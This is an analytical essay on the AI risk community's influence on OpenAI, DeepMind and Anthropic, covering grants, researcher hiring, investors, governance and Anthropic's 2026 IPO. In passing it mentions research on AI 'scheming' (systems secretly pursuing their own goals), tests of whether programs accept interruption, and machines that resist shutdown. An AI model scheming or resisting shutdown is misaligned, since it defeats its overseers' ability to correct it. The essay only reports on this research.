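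A defender of Moskovitz's position would answer that a lab's survival doesn't depend on a single breakthrough. Investors will often fund a good team with a good story and some smaller successes. That was true of OpenAI, whose early results came from video games and a robot hand. The grant probably sped OpenAI up a little in 2017 and 2018 and made little difference to its size by the time it built ChatGPT. Whether the grant was worthwhile despite this depends on what Karnofsky achieved in return, and there is very little public information about that.

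### The missing review

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and in more depth at the end of the three years. It decided in advance to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading labs, and how far its leaders and Open Philanthropy agreed about the risks. Critics complain that the public never got the answers.

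Moskovitz replied that he was not sure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. He wrote in general terms that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Both points are fair, since directors have to keep board business confidential, and a director who prevents a bad decision in conversation may leave no evidence of it. But only the first of the three questions required information about board business. Open Philanthropy could have answered the other two from public information and its own opinions. It had published a frank project-by-project assessment of the FLI grants, which cost it one twenty-fifth as much as the OpenAI grant.

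Karnofsky defended the grant on a podcast in January 2023. Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023) lists whether he regretted it among the episode's topics. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, because he thought it cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also said the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had been valuable, but he did not say which decisions had gone differently.

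He may have learned less about OpenAI from the board seat than he would have liked. When someone raised the subject of OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements with him in 2022, he said that he did not know whether the company used them and that he had not signed one himself. These agreements stop people from criticising a company after they leave, so a director concerned with safety, who needs staff to speak freely, has an obvious reason to ask about them.

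Without a review, supporters of the grant have pointed to later events. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years, and one supporter thought this alone showed that the grant was worthwhile. But Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier, and OpenAI employed many people who could have argued for the promise. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because if the computing power used in training grew about fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 supply.

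## Researchers who moved from MIRI, FHI and CHAI to the labs

Many of the first safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had worked at the AI risk community's institutes or taken its grants. The community may have changed the labs more by training these people than through Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, where he could urge the company to work on safety. That depends on how many of the labs' safety researchers the community supplied, and on whether the labs could have hired others.

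### Training routes

MIRI reached mathematicians and programmers mostly through short workshops, including local ones that volunteers ran under the name MIRIx. János Kramár organised two of these in Boston in 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute's booklet for the Puerto Rico conference. MIRI (2016) reported that Marcus Hutter's research group in Australia got the results for a paper on self-modifying machines at another MIRIx workshop. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work.

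The workshops introduced people to the problem but taught mathematics that the labs had little use for. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that MIRI's kind of research probably required a doctorate in logic, but that the field had a much greater shortage of people with doctorates in machine learning.

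FHI offered research posts and had closer contact with a lab. Around 2016 its researchers met DeepMind's every week and held a monthly technical safety seminar with them that alternated between Oxford and London, according to an FHI update. DeepMind's staff could therefore get to know an FHI researcher's work before that person applied for a job. In late 2017 FHI also started an AI governance programme, co-directed by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale. Labs later hired policy researchers from it.

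CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, could train people for longer. It launched in August 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, spread over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Russell's partners included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both worked on robots that learn, and professors at Cornell and Michigan. They planned to study how a machine could infer human values from text and video, and how it should handle goals with vague words such as "health".

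In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Open Philanthropy said it hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety part of mainstream computer science and lead more students to choose the subject. It had also been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that those who succeeded very often funded academic centres.

CHAI probably would not have opened without Open Philanthropy's grant. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from an American defence research agency and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. But most of this was committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more. He had applied for a government grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was fierce, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely donor. Its grant was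 $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that two years later CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Open Philanthropy renewed its founding grant to CHAI with $11,955,246 over five more years, partly to train students. It also gave $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hired machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. Including the founding grant, these grants total $18.4 million.

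CHAI's students came too late to help start the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. A doctorate takes about five years, so someone who began when the centre opened would have finished in about 2021. Rohin Shah finished his doctorate and joined DeepMind slightly earlier because he had already started at Berkeley, working on software that writes programs, before he switched to CHAI in 2017.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy also began a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning at any university. The funding did not determine what the students would later do at a lab. The first group included Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that beat professionals. He later worked at OpenAI on making its models better at reasoning.

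### Advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a charity rooted in effective altruism, advises people on careers that do good. In an interview on its podcast, Leike gave detailed advice on getting hired. He told listeners to study mathematics and computer science, choose harder courses over easier ones, and publish a paper before applying for a doctorate. He also advised them to choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one, and to read the speakers' papers before going to the big machine learning conferences. He said that people who tried to become independent safety researchers too early tended not to succeed.

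He also thought money was no longer the main obstacle. DeepMind wanted to hire more safety researchers but could not find enough people who had the training and cared about the subject. When a lab can't fill its vacancies, each extra candidate the community trains can make the team larger, rather than just adding to the competition for a job.

Leike thought people worried too much about doing ordinary AI research while building their skills. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic of the labs took the opposite view and complained that 80,000 Hours was hand-picking jobs at companies racing to build AGI. Some of the jobs were in engineering support or lobbying and had no connection to safety. 80,000 Hours removed an advertisement for a software engineer after the critic objected. The complaint is reasonable, because a charity that sends idealistic people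 to a lab also helps the lab's other work, and an engineer can easily change teams after joining.

The labs also recruited from the community. DeepMind's policy researchers advertised jobs on an effective altruism forum in *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy and Governance*. In 2022, two of its technical safety teams posted vacancies on a forum for alignment researchers. One reader who replied was halfway through a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, to move from general machine learning into safety. Community grants and forums could therefore help bring applicants to DeepMind.

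### Twelve people who made the move

The table lists people who worked for the community's organisations, advised them or received funding from them before joining a lab. The dates are for the first lab where each person did safety or policy work.

| Person | Earlier post | Support from the community | Lab and year | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain researcher | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2016 | Led the safety team |
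| Viktoriya Krakovna | Harvard doctoral student | Co-founder of FLI | DeepMind, 2016 | Safety research |
| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral researcher | Post at FHI | DeepMind, by 2017 | Learning from human feedback |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctoral student | $50,000 from FLI | OpenAI, by 2017 | Alignment research |
| Heather Roff | Scholar of war and ethics | FLI grant | DeepMind, by 2018 | Ethics research |
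| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher | Post at FHI | OpenAI, 2018 | Policy research |
| János Kramár | Statistician | Posts at MIRI and FLI | DeepMind, by 2020 | Research engineering |
| Long Ouyang | Independent researcher | $99,750 from FLI | OpenAI, by 2020 | Learning from human feedback |
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley doctoral student | Place at CHAI | DeepMind, about 2020 | Alignment research |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of AI governance at Oxford | Post at FHI | DeepMind, 2021 | Strategy and governance |
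| Evan Hubinger | Alignment researcher | Post at MIRI | Anthropic, 2023 | Testing alignment methods |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley professor | CHAI co-investigator | DeepMind, by 2024 | Heads safety and alignment |

Three of the twelve (Roff, Brundage and Dafoe) went to work on policy or ethics. Roff had spoken about autonomous weapons at the Puerto Rico conference, and by 2018 the University of Colorado Boulder listed her as a DeepMind research scientist. So the community's contacts brought the labs at least one person who mainly studied a danger of existing technology.

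A researcher's past ties to the community are weak evidence that the community caused their move to a lab. Amodei was already an established researcher when he began advising Open Philanthropy, and a lab would have wanted him anyway. The community's effect could vary widely between researchers, as shown by Krakovna and Leike, who both joined DeepMind when its safety team was very small.

### Viktoriya Krakovna and Jan Leike

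Krakovna studied mathematics, statistics and computer science, then began a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. In *Victoria Krakovna*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), she recalls joining the "rationality community" at Harvard, the readers and friends who had gathered around Yudkowsky's writing. They convinced her that AI safety was important, which led her to help found FLI. She met AI researchers at FLI's events and learned about their work, which moved her thesis towards machine learning. She ended up studying how to make machine learning systems interpretable, so that people can find out why they give the answers they do. After her doctorate, she joined DeepMind's safety team.

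The community seems to have made her concerned about AI risk, introduced her to the field and influenced her choice of topic. It may also have introduced her to her employers at the Puerto Rico conference, which she and DeepMind's founders helped to organise. Her account is from memory, and a good statistician might have moved into machine learning in those years anyway. But without the community, it's hard to see why she would have chosen safety, which almost nobody was paid to study.

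Krakovna said she was trying to solve problems with general AI before anyone had built it, so many of her assumptions were likely to be wrong, and her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She sometimes envied colleagues whose problems were more tangible.

FHI probably did less for Leike. He wrote his doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University under Hutter, who had also supervised the doctorate of DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Leike then spent about six months at FHI because he wanted to do theory. While there, he came to prefer experiments, because he thought few people were doing them on safety and progress would be easier that way, and DeepMind was a better place to do them.

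Leike had studied under Hutter and, with his record, could very likely have joined DeepMind without first going to FHI in Oxford. FHI gave him half a year to think about safety full-time, and may have convinced him that theory was the wrong approach for him. He kept a useful link to FHI as a research associate, and DeepMind's safety team continued to collaborate with the institute.

When he applied, DeepMind's safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him. They would hardly have done this for a junior researcher if they had set up the team only to please outsiders. They wanted researchers like him, and the AI risk community helped to provide them.

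### How many came from the community

Lists of authors are a fairer test of how common ties to the community were than a table of people chosen for their ties, because the labs drew up the lists for other reasons. A person counts here as having a tie if, before joining the lab, they had held a post at one of the community's organisations, advised one or taken money from one.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, had six authors. Four had ties to the AI risk community: Christiano, Amodei, Leike, and Legg, whose doctoral thesis had won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. Miljan Martic and Tom Brown have no such tie on record. But Christiano and Leike led the paper, so its author list is almost as selective a sample as the table.

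In November 2017 DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an eight-author paper that introduced simple simulated worlds for testing, for example, whether a program avoids side effects and accepts interruption. Leike, Krakovna and Legg pass the test. Tom Everitt came from Hutter's group and had worked on the paper that grew out of the MIRIx workshop. Laurent Orseau had attended the Puerto Rico conference and written a paper with FHI's Stuart Armstrong, but he did both after joining DeepMind, so neither can be why the lab hired him. The other three, Martic, Pedro Ortega and Andrew Lefrancq, appear to have come through ordinary machine learning or engineering. Three of the eight therefore pass the strict test, and five pass a more generous one that includes Everitt and Orseau.

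OpenAI's September 2019 paper "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also had eight authors. Two of them, Amodei and Christiano, had known ties to the AI risk community. The other six included Alec Radford, who had built OpenAI's first GPT models, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google Brain. Some of the six may have read the community's forums or belonged to effective altruism, so two is the minimum number with such ties.

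Lists of eight names are too short for meaningful percentages, and not everyone who signs a safety paper works on a safety team. Still, both members of OpenAI's safety team in July 2017 had ties to the community, and two years later the team's work depended on many people who apparently had none. The community supplied the people who started the work and chose its direction. Mainstream machine learning then supplied much of the staff, who could join a safety team only because one already existed. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for safety research.

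### The size of the field

One person active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the world researching catastrophic risks from AI. A reconstruction from lists of organisations first gave about 50 for that year, and a later version gave more than 100 for 2016. The later figure is probably too high, because that version applies each organisation's current number of safety staff to every earlier year. It counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in years when the company had hardly any.

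By 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, at 67 organisations, and roughly 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If the recollection of 30 people is right and most of them were technical researchers, the technical field grew about twentyfold in ten years, or 35 per cent a year. The 2025 total may well be too low, because some at DeepMind thought its team had passed 40 by then, and people who work only partly on safety are easy to miss.

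The labs also grew quickly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, five times the estimated number of technical safety researchers worldwide.

Getting into the field has also become harder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, received about twenty times as many applications as it had three years earlier and was nearly as selective as Harvard. Candidates are no longer scarce, as they were for Leike in 2018, so training one more person adds less than it did then. The community can therefore claim more credit for the hires of 2016 than for those of 2025.

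### The criticism of a closed network

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that a few institutes trained most of the people in the small field of AI safety, and that these institutes' view of the problem became the field's view. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, which formed where effective altruism overlapped with the study of existential risk. They follow this community through its career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

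Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, joins the forums, decides to devote a career to AI risk, and takes a job building language models. Krakovna's path was similar, except that she joined a lab to work on safety. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the same community supplies both the moral conviction and the technical claims. Its members bring its ideas into companies, universities and governments, and the paper argues that outsiders should know where those ideas came from before accepting them.

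Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics study harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about people. Many of them argue that attention, talent and money spent on an unlikely future catastrophe are not available for people whom AI is harming now, who often belong to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Engineers, in turn, complain that a demand for "justice" doesn't tell them what to change in a model.

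Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research using 6,442 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors into the two fields by keywords, then looked at who wrote papers with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

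The 83.1 per cent figure exaggerates the split because it seems to leave out authors who had published on both safety and ethics. They made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers, while 27 per cent had published only on safety and 22 per cent only on ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author, and for ethics the share was 68.2 per cent. If *x* is the number of collaborations between the two groups, there must be 2.77*x* within safety and 2.14*x* within ethics. The share within a group is then 4.91/5.91, or 83.1 per cent, which leaves no room for authors who had published on both. The figure does show that authors who had published on only one subject rarely worked with those who had published only on the other.

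The safety keywords also cover subjects, such as robustness, that engineers studied long before they had heard of MIRI, so the figures can't show that the AI risk community caused the separation.

Some of the criticism comes from people who take the dangers seriously. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by the renamed Open Philanthropy, describes a field in which funders and researchers share offices, houses and romantic partners. It quotes researchers who compared recent studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to ape research from fifty years ago. The scientists who taught apes sign language were eager for them to talk and overinterpreted their gestures. People who already expect AI to go rogue might make the same mistake.

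For most of the network's first decade, few outsiders wanted to join, which is a good reply to the charge that it shut them out. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The community turned to friends partly because only friends were interested. Hiring them was also quicker, as Alex Altair, an independent researcher, admitted when he described vetting applicants for his new team. But the lack of outside interest became a weaker excuse once safety was popular and thousands of qualified strangers were applying.

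The evidence for the distraction argument is mixed. Donors such as Tallinn gave because they feared a catastrophe, and most of their money would probably not otherwise have gone to research on biased software. Much of the labs' safety work also helps with present harms. *Concrete Problems* dealt with systems that fail on unfamiliar data, as Google's photo program did, and training chatbots on human feedback made them less abusive. In 2022, DeepMind's recruiters said they were interested in people mainly concerned about harm language models were already doing.

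Attention inside a lab is scarcer than donors' money. A company that has appointed a safety team may feel that it has dealt with safety, and the team's first members will decide which problems to study. Ahmed and colleagues are probably right about this, since the early teams at OpenAI and DeepMind chose alignment because their members cared about it.

The name of the field adds to the trouble. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) recommend counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, although many safety researchers and organisations talk as if only some harms counted. Under their definition, a study of biased medical software and a study of machines that resist shutdown belong to the same field, and funders would have to compare them on their merits. In 2018, Leike objected that the name implied other AI research was unsafe, but said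 the field was stuck with it.

### Departures from OpenAI

The people who joined DeepMind have mostly stayed longer than those who joined OpenAI. Krakovna was still at DeepMind more than eight years after she arrived. Dafoe is its Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, and Dragan directs its work on safety and alignment. Amodei, Christiano, Leike and Brundage have all left OpenAI. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Brundage left in October 2024 to research policy independently.

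Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR, which tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities, began as a project there. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then returned to OpenAI as a director.

Leike's departure is the most informative because he gave his reasons. He had joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of the superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and he joined Anthropic the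 same month (MDWiki, *Jan Leike*).

A lab can evidently hire the community's researchers without adopting their priorities. Leike had a senior post, a public promise of resources and a company co-founder as his co-lead, and he still lost the argument over the company's priorities. Other factors explain part of the departures from OpenAI. Anthropic offered similar work among former colleagues, and people who are content in their jobs seldom publish their reasons for staying. But DeepMind's researchers could also have moved to Anthropic, and fewer of the prominent ones did.

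Researchers who stay at a lab may also lose some freedom to report what they find. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he felt fairly well protected from commercial pressure for most of that time. But another former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who read papers before publication and worried mainly about appearances. Researchers who expected trouble chose other projects. He said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

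## Anthropic's first investors, 2021 to 2022

A group of OpenAI staff left in 2021 to build Anthropic, which Jan Leike joined in 2024. The AI risk community was involved in Anthropic from the start, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when Tallinn and Open Philanthropy put money into them. Several of Anthropic's founders had long worked with that community, and Tallinn led the company's first round of funding.

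### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic's (2021) funding announcement listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work on learning from human preferences. Those who left OpenAI included people who had started its safety research, made its models powerful, or done both.

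Accounts of why they left differ in emphasis. A New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes them as concerned that the AI field was not developing the technology for the good of humanity. In 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its move into commercial products, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to carry out your own with people you trust.

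If Amodei and others did try to get the board to remove Altman, the dispute was at least partly about who should run a powerful lab, and a bigger safety budget would probably not have kept them at OpenAI.

### Two funding rounds

Anthropic announced its first round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Besides Tallinn, the investors it named were Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which, according to the EA Forum, has since become Polaris Ventures. Not all of them were obvious members of the AI risk community. Schmidt, the former Google chairman, had dismissed Suleyman's warnings at the meeting of DeepMind's safety board.

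Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, nearly five times as large as the first, on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led the round, and FTX supplied $500 million of it. His senior colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic did not list Moskovitz or Schmidt this time.

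Bankman-Fried had invested in Anthropic in late 2021, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). He and Amodei moved in the same circles and shared a concern about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances connected them soon after Amodei left OpenAI. So the community probably helped Anthropic find its largest early investor as well as its first one.

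### What became of the FTX stake

FTX paid $500 million for 13.5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies that the company was worth about $3.7 billion. Anthropic had no product on sale at the time. In November 2022 FTX collapsed, with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

By the time FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024, Anthropic had raised more money and the stake had shrunk to about 8 per cent. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers in the first sale. A fund linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, took nearly $500 million worth, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, took nearly $100 million. The administrators then sold the rest for $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million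 sale*. (Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, but that is roughly what all the buyers paid together.)

Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested. The sales of FTX's shares brought in 2.7 times that amount, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. Just before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the same shares were worth about $35 billion. FTX's dishonesty brought the effective altruism community a scandal. If the company had been honest, the stake might have become by far the largest fund for the community's causes, because Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune.

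### What an investor gets that a donor does not

Anthropic's first funding round was four times the size of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The company did not disclose how much each investor contributed.

| | Grant to OpenAI | Anthropic's first round | Anthropic's second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2017 | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $30 million over three years | $124 million | $580 million |
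| Main source | Open Philanthropy | Led by Tallinn | FTX |
| Ownership | None | Shares | Shares |
| Known formal influence | One seat on the board | Moskovitz as a non-voting board observer | None: FTX's shares had no votes |

An investor owns a stake in the company and can sell it later, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was gone once OpenAI had spent it. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic grew to be worth billions of dollars, which he can in principle spend on AI safety. Tallinn has a deliberate policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on making AI safer.

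Moskovitz had less control as an investor, however, than Open Philanthropy had as a donor. Open Philanthropy had a voting director, while Moskovitz had an observer's seat and could hear the board's discussions but not vote.

Shares also give their owner a reason to want the company to grow. In early 2025 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

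### How much of the early work was safety

Neither funding announcement gives the number of employees who worked on safety. By April 2022 Anthropic had around 40 staff, and nearly all the research it described could arguably be called safety research. One group was working out mathematically how small language models produce their answers. Others trained models to be "helpful and harmless" and released a dataset so that other labs could do the same. The company had also examined how a model's performance can change suddenly, and it was setting up teams to study policy and effects on society.

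This is a much larger share than at OpenAI in July 2017, when the safety team was two people out of about 55. But the comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's focus on safety, because the same researchers were also building the models. In 2021 Amodei described the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and only "reliable" is about safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product, as was already clear from RLHF.

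At $300,000 each, the rate Farquhar used for researchers at companies, 40 people would cost $12 million a year, or about 2 per cent of Anthropic's second round. Anthropic wanted most of the rest for "large-scale experimental infrastructure", which in practice means a great many computers. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need large models to study. That may well be true, but it means a lab founded for safety has to keep up with the labs it is worried about.

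Anthropic later wrote that it finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

### The trust that elects the board

Daniela Amodei said in April 2022 that Anthropic was now "focusing on ensuring" it had the right culture and governance, so its best-known safeguard was not yet in place when the first investors invested. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to.

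In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes who now controls the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

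The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Roughly the same coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but at Anthropic it would have a formal way to prevail. Stokel-Walker (2026) makes the same comparison in *As Anthropic Goes Public* and asks who could say no if profit and the mission conflicted.

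An employee who joined in 2021 defended the trust in an online debate in 2025, pointing out that its power to appoint directors is legally binding and that it receives reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before release. A critic accepted the legal point but replied that the trust had made its appointments late, left some of its own seats empty and seemed to defer to the company's leaders. Nobody has yet seen the trustees oppose the founders on something important, so it is hard to know whether they would.

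### People and money since then

People from the AI risk community were prominent in Anthropic's governance at first. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and then worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board until 2024. The first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included Paul Christiano; Zach Robinson, who ran the American arm of a group of effective altruist charities; and Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI.

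The membership of Anthropic's board and trust has since changed. A partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined the board with the third round of funding, as Anthropic announced in 2023. Muehlhauser, Christiano and Matheny have left. The newest trustee is an astrophysicist, Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety.

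Holden Karnofsky, once the person best placed to fund Anthropic's critics, joined the company's staff in early 2025 to work on its safety policies.

Money has been slower to come back. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share donation scheme, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add roughly $53 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but the prospectus calls those promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

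Nobody has published a figure for how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for the global poor and for wild animals were also preparing for donations. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If even 1 per cent of the employees' own pledges went to AI safety, it would be $230 million, over thirty times the budget of FLI's 2015 grant programme.

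It would also make the field dependent on one company. A safety charity funded by Anthropic shares, or by donations from people who own them, loses money when the share price falls. That would make it harder for the charity to campaign for Anthropic to stop training new models.

### The criticism of 2025 and Tallinn's answer

In 2025 a critic from within the AI risk community argued that its members should never have helped Anthropic get started. The critic said their money had helped create another competitor in the race to AGI, and their support had persuaded worried people, including talented engineers, that the company deserved their trust. The critic thought the community should have coordinated to prevent another AGI company from starting, but conceded that this would have alienated the founders and ended the community's influence over them.

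Tallinn replied in the comments that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He said that without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI, and that the founders might even have got a better price for their shares. He thought they chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

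He also owned AI shares because they are worth most if AI progresses quickly, which is when he thinks safety work will most need his money. Suppose a donor has $10 million in shares that would grow to $50 million if AI advances fast and fall to $5 million if it stalls. For someone who wants to spend on AI safety, that is better than having $10 million either way, because the donor has more money in the more dangerous case.

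The plan works only if the donor can sell the shares in time. Tallinn admitted that he often can't, because private shares are hard to sell, and that his policy therefore does badly if AGI arrives very soon. The plan also assumes that the investment itself does not make fast progress more likely, which was the point in dispute.

### Whether ordinary investors would have paid

The funding market of 2021 mostly supports Tallinn's account of the first round. Venture capitalists invested record sums that year, some of it in companies like Anthropic. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers to build language models, raised $40 million that September. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president, raised $65 million the following April.

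Both amounts are well below $124 million, though, and the Financial Times described Anthropic's first round as "record cash". But Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, so he could probably have asked for more than Cohere or Adept. My best guess is that Anthropic would otherwise have been a similar company with somewhat less money, or with the same money from investors who wanted a product sooner.

FTX's investment would have been harder to replace. In late 2021, very few investors would have paid $500 million for a nonvoting minority stake in a young company with nothing to sell. Cohere raised only $125 million in February 2022. Money became plentiful later, when Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic around the end of 2022 and Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023. But by then Anthropic had a working chatbot, which FTX's money had probably helped build. Without Bankman-Fried,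 Anthropic might have reached the same point a year or so later. If the community's money sped up the race, most of the effect came from him rather than from Tallinn or Moskovitz.

Tallinn's answer is weakest on trust. A venture capitalist could have supplied the same money, but that investment would not have shown that someone who had worried about AI since 2009 thought Anthropic worth backing. Tallinn accepted that friendly investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. This concern had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and an early participant in the community's debates, turned down a chance to invest, largely because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

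The critic suggested that Tallinn could publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that prospective employees would know what to watch for. This would have been easy for him and would have addressed much of the complaint about trust.

### Anthropic's safety record in late 2026

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At the opening ceremony, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company can also cite the $40 million it gave that year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

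Some of the people who helped Anthropic get started are less satisfied with it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading lab should slow down. Good safety research cannot resolve this complaint, because a company can do excellent alignment research and still move too fast for anyone to use the results.

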